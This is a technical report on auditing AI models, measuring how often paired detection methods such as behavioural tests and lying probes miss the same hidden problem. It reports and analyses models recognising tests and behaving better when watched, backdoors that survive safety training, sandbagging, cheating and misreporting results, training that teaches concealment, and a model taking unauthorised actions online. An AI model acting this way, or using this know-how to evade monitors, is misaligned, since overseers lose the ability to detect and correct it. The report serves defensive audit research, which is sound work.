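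When testing methods for detecting deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), the auditor also needs several sound models with harmless oddities, to measure how often each method raises a false alarm. The blue team in the sandbagging game had only one trusted model for comparison, and it was a poor guide because sound models varied in which prompts they responded to.

An auditor with no particular problem in mind should probably start with two automated behavioural techniques, such as text completion and user messages, and put any remaining effort into reading the model's internals. On AuditBench, good automation helped far more than access to activations did. This advice is weakest for models that learned a behaviour from examples and were then penalised for confessing it. No tool tested on those models improved much on ordinary chat, and adding a second one gives little reason for extra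 confidence.

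## Checking a pair for shared blind spots

Two audit methods can work very differently and still depend on the same prompts, language model or list of suspected problems. Before running either method, auditors can look for such dependencies by listing the conditions that could cause either one to fail and marking those that would cause both to fail.

### A table of failure conditions

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) drew up such a table for AI safety techniques. Developers often combine several protections in the hope that one will hold if the others fail, but this helps little if they all fail under the same conditions.

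Three of the seven techniques train a model on feedback from people (RLHF), another AI (RLAIF) or a weaker supervisor (weak-to-strong). In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the activations linked to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, which then learn from the combined result.

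The seven conditions are broad. Developers may be unwilling to pay for safety, or AI abilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. A model may learn early in training to fake good behaviour, and several AIs may collude. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make it misbehave in many other areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Judging an answer may be no easier than producing it, and a model may generalise from its safety training in a dangerous way.

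| Technique | Safety costs too much | Extreme or sudden ability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging is hard | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| RLAIF | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
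| Debate | Unclear | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Representation engineering | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The three feedback techniques share five failure conditions, so combining them adds little protection. Debate and representation engineering share only one, dangerous generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

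The table covers ways of training and designing models. Dung and Mai deliberately leave out safety evaluations, so an auditor can reuse the table's format but not its verdicts. "Fails" means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, which is too vague to calculate a joint failure rate from. They also picked conditions general enough to affect many techniques, which makes the overlap look larger than it would in a complete list. Some verdicts are debatable even within the paper. The table lists iterated amplification as holding against deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write that it may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory.

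For a pair of audit methods, the useful conditions are more concrete. Seven of them deserve a check.

### Both methods run on the same prompts

If the auditors run the probe on the transcripts of the behavioural test, both methods will miss misbehaviour that depends on a trigger the testers never tried. FAR.AI's probe caught nearly all of one model's false denials, but almost none when a single line about the customer changed. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which a model misbehaved only when its prompt contained a particular trigger, and this backdoor survived three standard kinds of safety training.

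An audit report that describes a single set of conversations probably has this weakness. Two sets can also share a gap if both came from the same seed instructions or the same briefing. If nobody told either team that treaties mattered, both sets may omit the treaty that makes the government adviser slant its advice.

Real conversations supply prompts that no tester thought of. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI simulates a new model's deployment using de-identified conversations that users had with a recent model. But if a trigger occurs in only one real conversation in 100,000, the auditors need about 300,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of including it. The conversations also have to come from the right users, since the treaty will hardly ever come up when students ask for help with homework.

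OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see such conversations, which are private. An outside auditor can still take each method's prompts from a different source, or choose a second method that needs no prompts, such as searching the training data.

### The model recognises the test

Suppose the disloyal adviser detects that it is being tested and gives honest, balanced advice. The judge then has no slanted answer to mark, and a probe for lying has no lie to detect. Both methods give clean results on a model that would slant its advice for a real client.

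Recent models often recognise tests. In Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected this awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong user cheema, reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached that score, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

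Counting the transcripts in which a model mentions a test is a poor way to measure whether it recognizes that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's internal representation of being tested and its tendency to say so don't necessarily go together. Even two measures from the same developer can conflict. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, the model mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors, but the data from Petri showed the opposite. Anthropic believed the Petri result was wrong.

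How often a model recognises a test is also a poor guide to how much that recognition changes its behaviour. cheema's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 card gives neither the direction nor the size of this effect. To measure it, researchers have to change the model's awareness of being tested and observe how its behaviour changes.

Anthropic did this by steering Claude Opus 4.6 to suppress its representations of being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and other results changed little. *Claude Opus 4.6*, another review, quotes two explanations from the company. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than the tests suggest. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real requests. Similar steering of Claude Mythos Preview increased cooperation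 with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's card. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

Telling a model about the test can have a much larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it). peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and covers one environment. But if the rates are right, the chance that ten runs all come back clean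 is less than 2 per cent without the line and 48 per cent with it.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models working as agents on long tasks that contained warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation produced no significant change. Telling it what the evaluation was testing improved the results a lot if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them a lot if it was wrong. The line in peralice's experiment came close to stating the purpose, because it said that the benchmark measured behaviour. That may explain why the two findings seem to conflict.

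All six models also did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the evaluation's purpose. Evaluation awareness can therefore produce false alarms as well as misses, so an auditor can't correct for it by assuming that every model behaves better when tested.

The effect on a pair of clean results can still be large. Suppose that 30 per cent of disloyal models recognise the test and pass both methods, and that among the rest, one method misses 20 per cent and the other independently misses 30 per cent. Both methods then miss 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 34.2 per cent of disloyal models. With a 10 per cent prior and no false alarms, two clean results leave a 3.7 per cent chance that the model is disloyal. An auditor who measured both miss rates on model organisms that never notice tests would expect 0.66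 per cent. This mistake is easy to make because small, older models may notice tests less often than the model under audit.

A good check is to repeat part of the audit after altering the model's awareness of being evaluated and see whether either method's results change. The effect can depend on the wording of the prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model whose outputs contain a marker more often when the prompt presents the situation as a test. Adding a statement that the scenario is not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, while adding one that the model is in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Steering with vectors worked less well than prompting. Strong steering can also damage a model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Qwen3-32B returned empty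 answers at some settings, which an auditor could mistake for clean results.

More realistic tests also help. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes scenarios that Anthropic builds from real internal transcripts and runs on realistic infrastructure. Anthropic admits that its measures of test awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

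A probe for lying has an advantage over the judge here if the auditors question the model directly. An adviser that denies its loyalty to pass a test is lying, even if it behaves well in the rest of the conversation, so the probe may catch the denial when the judge finds nothing to flag.

### One language model does several jobs

An automated audit may use language models to write the test conversations, judge them and label the probe's training examples, and often the same model does all three. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the investigator in AuditBench, labelled politically sensitive answers for *Telling FIBS* and rated training conversations in the secret loyalty study. An auditor who combined all three approaches would rely on Haiku's judgement at every stage. If Haiku mistakes slanted but fluent advice for honest advice, it will pass that advice as a judge, and a probe trained on its labels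 will learn the same mistake.

Using different models only partly solves the problem of shared blind spots, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random choice |
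|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more. A pair that shared neither would therefore still agree far more often than chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

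This measure doesn't carry over directly to audits. Two methods that both pass a disloyal model have given the same wrong answer, so their rate of agreement when both are wrong is always 100 per cent. An auditor needs to know how often both are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that does carry over. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

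κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The full version, called CAPA, uses the probabilities each model gives to each possible answer, so it also accounts for how confident the models are and treats different wrong answers as disagreement. When there are only two outcomes and no probabilities, it reduces to an older measure called error consistency. Observed agreement is then the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong. If the two accuracies are *a₁* and *a₂*, expected agreement is *a₁a₂* + (1 − *a₁*)(1 − *a₂*). A κ of zero means the errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

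In the invented counts from the start of the report, the behavioural test and the probe both caught 62 of 100 flawed models and both missed 12, so observed agreement is 74 per cent. Their accuracies of 80 and 70 per cent give an expected agreement of 0.56 + 0.06 = 62 per cent. κ is therefore (0.74 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 0.32.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since good models resemble good judges, but after the team controlled for accuracy the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B,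 although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51 per cent to 41. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of error when they treated a judge's own answers as the key. The judge then marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

The overlap seems to grow as models improve. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models in both studies are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found shared mistakes, though on a narrower subject. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

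At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions. A majority vote discards the correct answer when only one model gives it, because nobody knows which model to trust. This suggests that an auditor would do better to treat a single judge's alarm as a reason to investigate, for example by asking the same maths question in another language. That approach produces more false alarms, but it can catch problems that only one judge notices. The legal questions had known answers, and neither this study nor the two larger ones tested judges on hidden loyalties.

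To spot the problem, a reader can list which language model wrote the prompts, judged the answers and labelled the examples. Kim and colleagues advise using known correct answers to measure a judge's error rate separately for each model it marks. For an audit, this means having people label a sample of the transcripts and of the probe's training examples. They have to check the model's work rather than its account of it. peralice thought a grader was wrong to flag Fable 5.2 for cheating, because the model's explanations sounded honest, and only later noticed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

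### Both methods learned from the same model organisms

Auditors choose a probe's layer and threshold, or a behavioural test's prompts, by seeing what works on models with planted problems. If both methods are tuned on the same models, each becomes good at detecting those problems. Their joint miss rate on these models then looks low, but it is weak evidence of how often both would miss problems that neither was tuned on.

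Picking the best of several probes can by itself produce much of the apparent improvement. Suppose a team tries ten probes on 20 model organisms, and each probe really catches 60 per cent of such problems, or 12 of the 20 on average. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will catch about 15 by luck. The team will then report a miss rate of roughly 25 per cent for a probe that actually misses 40 per cent.

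The evidence that shared model organisms make two methods fail together is indirect. Results for Apollo's probe and for internal readings of secret words both changed greatly with the choice of organisms, but neither study measured how that choice affects the overlap between two methods' failures.

Auditors can guard against overfitting their methods to the practice models by keeping some model organisms for a single final test. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a study of activation steering, follows a strict version of this rule. Once its selection procedure has chosen a setting, later tests can't change that choice, so the final result tests a fixed claim. For a pair of methods, the reserved models should contain kinds of behaviour that neither team has seen, because new copies of a familiar behaviour would reward the same tuning. If the methods miss much more often on the reserved models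 than on the practice models, the original estimates of their miss rates were probably too low.

### The developer trains on the audit's results

When an audit finds a problem, the developer usually tries to train it away. The training may remove the problem, or it may teach the model to behave well only in situations like those in the audit. The AuditBench models, for instance, learned to confess less but kept their behaviour. If the developer then repeats both methods on the same kinds of conversation, both may give clean results.

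Training against an internal reading carries a similar risk. Dung and Mai warn that combining representation engineering with training may make a model better at deceiving rather than remove the deception. A clean reading then loses its value, because the training changed the signal it depends on.

Developers address this risk in their safety cases. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model's alignment assessment faced little significant risk from contamination or Goodhart's law, the tendency of a score to stop being a good measure once people aim for it. A reader of two clean results should look for such an argument and the evidence behind it.

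Feeding findings back into training isn't always harmful. OpenAI built new evaluations from failures it had observed in a long-running model and reports that improving on them led to safer behaviour in production. The production results are a useful check because they come from outside those evaluations. A developer can check a pair of methods in the same way, by using one method's findings in training and keeping the other's prompts and scores from everyone who trains the model. If only the first method's results improve, the training has probably hidden the problem rather than fixed it.

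### Nobody named the problem

If the auditors never considered foreign loyalties, both methods may work perfectly and still pass the adviser. Improving the methods cannot bring the joint miss rate below the rate of misses caused by this oversight.

Safety cases often include the assumption that the list of problems is long enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. Risk estimates can also change quickly. That summer, in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes this and another incident to poor operational security and to the model's motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models rates the risk of catastrophic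 harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

Auditors had thought about harmful actions before then, so the problem wasn't entirely unnamed. But the estimate changed because of incidents, not because of a planned search for the two problems. Redwood Research had already questioned how strong a conclusion such assessments can support. In its analysis of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, it agrees that the model probably had no unknown tendencies that would raise the risk, but it bases this largely on prior beliefs. It finds weaknesses in much of the evidence that the assessment would have caught a misaligned model.

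A pair is exposed to this cause if every result in the audit report comes from a question that somebody wrote in advance. One of the two methods should therefore be open-ended. An investigator agent that has to guess a model's hidden behaviour can find a loyalty that nobody suspected, and so can a search of the training data for anything alarming. Auditors can also add questions based on incidents. Anthropic uses case studies, such as those of an agent hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript, to turn vague worries into behaviour that others can test for.

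### The same team, deadline, access or version

Two methods can fail together for reasons unrelated to the methods themselves. If one team has only a week to run both, it may drop the slowest checks from each. If the developer withholds the same logs from two teams, neither team can examine them.

It is especially important to check which version of the model each method examined. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, reports that METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, and suggests that METR probably ran only a few tests. Testing a stronger version is a cautious way to measure maximum ability, since the released model can probably do less. But if the developer introduced a hidden loyalty in the last weeks of training, the early version would not have it, and two methods that both examined that version would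 both correctly find nothing.

A reader should check which exact version of the model each method examined, and when, and look for any planned checks that the auditors left out. The easiest remedy is to rerun a small part of both methods on the released model. Two teams with separate access can reduce the other shared blind spots, as long as they don't agree on a plan first.

### Applying the table to one pair

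Suppose a single team audits the government adviser. It runs 300 automated conversations, scores them with a language model and checks the same transcripts with a probe for lying. The scoring model also labelled the probe's training examples. The team tuned both methods on the same model organisms and examined a version of the adviser from two weeks before release. The table applies Dung and Mai's approach to this example, and its last column shows what a few changes would achieve.

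| Condition | Behavioural test | Probe for lying | After a change to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation mentions the treaty | Misses | Misses | Less likely to defeat both if the probe also runs on real conversations with government clients |
| The adviser recognises the test | Misses | Misses | The probe may catch a denial if the team asks about the loyalty |
| The scoring model accepts slanted advice | Misses | May miss, having learned from its labels | Less likely to defeat both if people label the probe's examples |
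| The loyalty is unlike the planted ones | May miss | May miss | Unknown until the team tests both methods on reserved models |
| The developer trained against earlier findings | May miss | May miss | Less likely to defeat both if the developer never sees the probe's scores |
| Nobody suspects a foreign loyalty | Misses unless it appears by chance | Misses | Still defeats both, unless the team adds an open-ended method |
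| The loyalty arose in the last two weeks | Misses | Misses | No longer defeats both if the team reruns them on the released version |

In the original plan, every condition could cause both methods to fail, even though one analyzes text and the other analyzes activations. Most of the changes take little work. Rerunning the methods and asking direct questions might take a day or two, but real government conversations may be impossible to get.

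One condition may matter more than all the others together, so counting the rows would be a mistake. If the adviser recognises nearly every test, fixing the labels will hardly change the joint miss rate. The team should give each condition a rough probability and work first on the one that accounts for the most joint misses. Those probabilities will be guesses, and the table can't show how often the two methods fail together.

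### Do different mechanisms mean different misses?

Auditors often justify a pair of methods by pointing out that one studies outputs and the other studies internals. The sandbagging game and the railway signalling experiment give this argument some support, since different methods did well on different problems in both.

But pairing methods with different mechanisms removes only the shared misses that come from the mechanism. Most of the seven conditions concern the prompts, the labels, the list of problems or the version of the model instead.

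Safety techniques that look different may also do much the same thing. Goel and colleagues cite the example of unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but later work found that the two function similarly. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that even switching to models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, may not diversify mistakes enough.

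Goel and colleagues use shared mistakes as a sign of shared mechanisms, following earlier research on image classifiers. But Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs showed that shared mistakes don't prove a shared mechanism.

A difference in mechanism is a good reason to try a pair of methods, but weak evidence that their misses are independent. The evidence is stronger when the auditors can name a kind of problem that one method should catch and the other should miss, and then confirm this on models with that problem. For a probe and a judge, the obvious candidate is a false denial that reads exactly like a true one, which the probe should catch and the judge should miss. Slanted advice that is literally true tests the reverse, because a judge who knows the subject might notice the slant and a probe for lying would probably miss it.

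## Measuring how often two methods miss the same problem

A team that wants the joint miss rate for its own pair of methods has to measure it, most directly by running both on the same model organisms.

### Running the comparison

The team needs models with the planted problem, and sound models as well if it wants to count false alarms. It then takes four steps:

1. Before the audit starts, the team writes down each method's prompts, threshold, budget and number of runs, and what will count as a finding.
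2. Two groups run the methods separately on the same versions of the models. Neither group knows which models have the problem, and neither sees the other's results.
3. Somebody who knows the planted problems marks each report. If a method reports flattery in a model whose planted problem is a secret loyalty, it has missed the loyalty.
4. The team enters every model with the problem in a two-by-two table of findings and clean results. It lists crashed runs and answers that a judge refused to score separately, because counting them as clean would hide misses.

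The comparison should copy the real audit as closely as possible. If the auditors will run their probe on transcripts from the behavioural test, the comparison must do the same, or it will understate how often both methods miss the same problem. It should also use the same number of runs, because repeated runs can greatly reduce the chance of a miss. An investigator agent that names the problem in a quarter of its runs on some model has only about a 1 per cent chance of missing it in all of 16 independent runs (0.75^16 ≈ 0.01). The audit will still miss the problem if nobody recognises the right answer among the wrong ones.

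Suppose the team gets the invented counts from the start of the report. Both methods find the problem in 62 models (*a*), only the behavioural test finds it in 18 (*b*), only the probe finds it in 8 (*c*), and both miss it in 12 (*d*). Phi is then:

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)) = 600 ÷ 1,833 = 0.33

Each figure needs an interval, because another 100 models would give somewhat different counts. For a share *p* of *n* models, Wilson's formula gives a 95 per cent interval that behaves well even in small samples:

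(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate (12 of 100) | 12% | 7–20% |
| Probe's miss rate on models that the behavioural test passed (12 of 20) | 60% | 39–78% |
| Phi | 0.33 | 0.12–0.53 |

The interval for phi, calculated with the standard large-sample approximation, excludes zero, so the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the overlap is much less certain. With a 10 per cent prior and no false alarms, a joint miss rate between 7 and 20 per cent means that a model with two clean results has a 0.8 to 2.2 per cent chance of having the problem.

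A team with little money can run the cheaper method on every model and the expensive one only on the models the cheaper one passed. This gives the joint miss rate but not the expensive method's overall miss rate, which the team needs to calculate phi.

### An example from AuditBench

AuditBench, the set of 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, allows a partial calculation. Sheshadri and colleagues report how often their agent found each of two behaviours in two configurations, with 64 runs per behaviour in each configuration. The agent could only chat with the model in one, and could also read summaries and transcripts from Petri, the automated auditing tool, in the other.

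The two behaviours are deferring to users who are wrong and withholding information from users who might harm animals. The last column of the table is the product of the two miss rates for each behaviour, which assumes that separate runs on the same behaviour miss it independently.

| Behaviour | Missed with chat alone | Missed with Petri | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defers to users | 47 of 64 (73.4%) | 23 of 64 (35.9%) | 26.4% |
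| Protects animals | 4 of 64 (6.3%) | 27 of 64 (42.2%) | 2.6% |
| Average | 39.8% | 39.1% | 14.5% |

Multiplying the average miss rates gives 15.6 per cent (0.398 × 0.391). The average of the separate products is 14.5 per cent, so the two configurations miss the same problem slightly less often than they would by chance. The difference, about −0.01, is the covariance from the difficulty model, and phi is about −0.04.

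A plausible cause of this pattern is that Petri holds conversations of up to 15 turns. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that it complements ordinary prompting on behaviours that need several turns to appear. Petri's summaries also distracted the agent. When the agent read them, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

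The result is too fragile to justify treating the two configurations as independent. Each behaviour has four versions with different training, and some versions may be harder for both configurations. If the misses coincided as much as possible within each behaviour, the joint miss rate would be 21 per cent instead of 14.5. If they coincided as little as possible, it would be about 5 per cent. The 64 runs also provide less information than 64 runs with separate transcripts would, because the team saved one collection of 50 Petri transcripts per model and used it in all 16 runs on that model.

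The two configurations also aren't separate methods, because the same language model investigates in both and the agent with Petri can still chat. To measure the joint miss rate properly, an auditor would have one team work only from Petri's transcripts.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviours to illustrate a contrast, and they differ greatly from the other twelve. Across all 14 behaviours, the agent missed 64.5 per cent of the time with chat alone and 69.1 per cent with Petri, which implies about 69 and 74 per cent on the other twelve. Miss rates this high mean that many misses must coincide. Over the whole set, the joint miss rate for one run of each must lie between 34 and 64.5 per cent, and would be 45 per cent if the methods missed independently. The two contrasting behaviours gave a joint miss rate of 14.5 per cent, less than half the lowest possible figure for the set.

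The study's appendix charts each configuration's success on each of the 56 models, and the team has released the models and the agent. Anyone repeating the calculation should multiply the miss rates model by model before averaging, because this also captures differences between the four versions.

### How many models are enough

A team that finds no joint misses hasn't shown that the joint miss rate is zero. If the true rate is *j*, the chance of seeing no joint miss in *n* independent models is (1 − *j*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

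highest joint miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For quick work, 3 ÷ *n* is close enough. The table also shows how far the limit rises after a single joint miss.

| Separate cases | Limit after no joint miss | Limit after one joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19% | 30% |
| 56 | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Suppose two methods had no joint misses on AuditBench. If its 56 models count as separate cases, the joint miss rate is at most about 5 per cent. But the models cover only 14 behaviours, with four versions of each, and two methods that can find a secret loyalty in one version may well find it in the other three. If only the behaviours count as separate cases, the limit rises to 19 per cent. With a 10 per cent prior and no false alarms, the chance of a problem after two clean results is at most 0.6 per cent under the first limit and 2.1 per cent under the second.

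The truth probably lies in between, because the versions are related but not copies. The average success rate across the agent's tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest of the four types of training and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Survey statisticians adjust for such groups by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. With four versions per behaviour and a correlation of 0.5, the 56 models count as about 22 independent cases, which puts the limit at about 13 per cent.

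More runs on the same models show more precisely how hard each model is to audit, but not how the methods perform on behaviours that the set leaves out. A team with money for another 56 audits would usually learn more by testing new behaviours than by testing new versions of the old ones.

Showing that two methods are close to independent takes even more models. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of φ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a team needs roughly 7.85 ÷ φ² models with the problem. That is about 75 models for a phi of 0.33, about 200 for a phi of 0.2 and nearly 800 for a phi of 0.1. Finding no significant correlation in a test of 30 models is therefore very weak evidence that the methods are close to independent.

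### When nobody knows which models have the problem

Auditors of real models don't have a list of each model's actual problems to check against. Two older techniques use only the audit results to estimate what both methods missed, but each technique requires an assumption about how the methods overlap.

Capture-recapture comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, tag and release them, then count how many fish in a second catch have tags. Software engineers have used the same idea when several reviewers inspect one program for faults. Auditors can use it when they look for many problems at once, for example across all of a developer's models.

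Suppose behavioural tests find 12 problems, internal readings find 10, and 8 problems are on both lists. The internal readings found 8 of the 12 problems on the behavioural list, or two-thirds. If they also find two-thirds of all problems, the total is:

12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

The two lists contain 14 different problems between them, so by this estimate about one remains unfound. The estimate is reliable only if the methods miss problems independently. When some problems are easy for both methods to find and others are hard for both, the lists share more entries than they would by chance, and the estimated total is too low.

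Suppose there are actually 20 problems, so both methods missed six. The counts of 12, 10 and 8 stay the same. The miss rates are 40 and 50 per cent, the joint miss rate is 30 per cent instead of the 20 expected under independence, and phi is 0.41. The auditors would still estimate 15 problems. The usual margin for sampling error extends only to about 17, because it doesn't allow for correlation.

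False alarms make the estimate too high. If two of the 12 behavioural findings were mistakes that the internal readings did not repeat, the estimate should have been 12.5 (10 × 10 ÷ 8). Before calculating it, the auditors therefore have to confirm each finding and decide which entries describe the same problem. The result is best treated as a minimum, because the two methods probably miss the same problems more often than they would if their misses were independent.

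Latent-class models come from medicine, where researchers often have to judge tests for an infection without any perfect test to compare them with. The model treats each patient's true condition as unknown and looks for the infection rate, miss rates and false-alarm rates that best explain the results. For two audit methods, the share of models that get two clean results is:

*s*(*m₁m₂* + *c₁*) + (1 − *s*)((1 − *f₁*)(1 − *f₂*) + *c₀*)

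Here *s* is the share of models with the problem, *m₁* and *m₂* are the two methods' miss rates, and *f₁* and *f₂* are their false-alarm rates. The covariance *c₁* measures how much the two methods' results vary together on models with the problem, and *c₀* measures the same for sound models.

Two methods supply too little data to estimate every unknown. Their results fill four cells of a table, but only three of the numbers are free because the cells must add up to the total. The formula has seven unknowns. Assuming independence removes the two covariances and leaves five. Researchers can test two groups with different infection rates, which gives six free numbers for six unknowns, but then they have no data left to check the assumption of independence.

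In an invented example of what this can hide, auditors examine 1,000 real models with two methods that never raise false alarms. The columns show two situations that could be true.

| | 100 models have the problem | 150 models have the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods find it | 56 | 56 |
| Only the behavioural test finds it | 24 | 24 |
| Only the probe finds it | 14 | 14 |
| Both methods miss it | 6 | 56 |
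| Sound models | 900 | 850 |
| Phi among models with the problem | 0 | 0.5 |

In both cases the auditors see 906 models with two clean results. The chance that such a model has the problem is 0.7 per cent if the left-hand column is true and 6.2 per cent if the right-hand one is. The auditors cannot calculate from these results which column is true.

Adding a third and a fourth method would help. Four methods give 15 free numbers, and there are only nine unknowns if the methods are independent, so some information is left for estimating the overlap. But a problem that all four methods always miss would still not show up in the results. The most informative addition is a much deeper examination of a random sample of the models that passed. If the right-hand column were true, a random 100 of the 906 would include about six models with the problem, and a deeper method that could recognise them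 would almost certainly find at least one.

Auditors can also use miss rates and covariances from model organisms as starting values in the formula. The accuracy of the result then depends on whether real models with hidden problems behave like the model organisms.

### Traces left by narrow training

Researchers usually make a model organism by briefly training an ordinary model on data about one behaviour. A real problem would more likely develop during long training on varied data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that brief, narrow training can leave traces that make a method for reading a model's internals look much better than it is.

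They examined 33 organisms, built on seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations over the first five tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the planted behaviour, the difference often pointed to that behaviour. In a model that had acquired a preference for cats through training on lists of numbers, the difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty". When the team added the difference to an organism's activations as it generated text, the output resembled the training data.

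An investigator agent that saw these results and could send five prompts worked out the broad purpose of the training for 30 of the 33 organisms, or 91 per cent. An agent that did not see the results succeeded on 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. The agents missed 9 and 61 per cent respectively, so the share of this set that both missed cannot exceed 9 per cent.

That figure would probably not hold for a real model. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the kind of broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. If an internal reading found nothing in such a model, the two methods together would miss as often as the behavioural test alone, which here would be 61 per cent of the time. The internal reading also requires the model from before the training, which an outside auditor may not have.

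The team thinks the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model improves its predictions by representing that subject all the time. Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces. When the data contained equal amounts of unrelated and original text, no agent scored above the grade for naming the broad topic. But the extra text also made some models learn the planted facts less well, which may explain part of the weakening.

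### Same behaviour, different training

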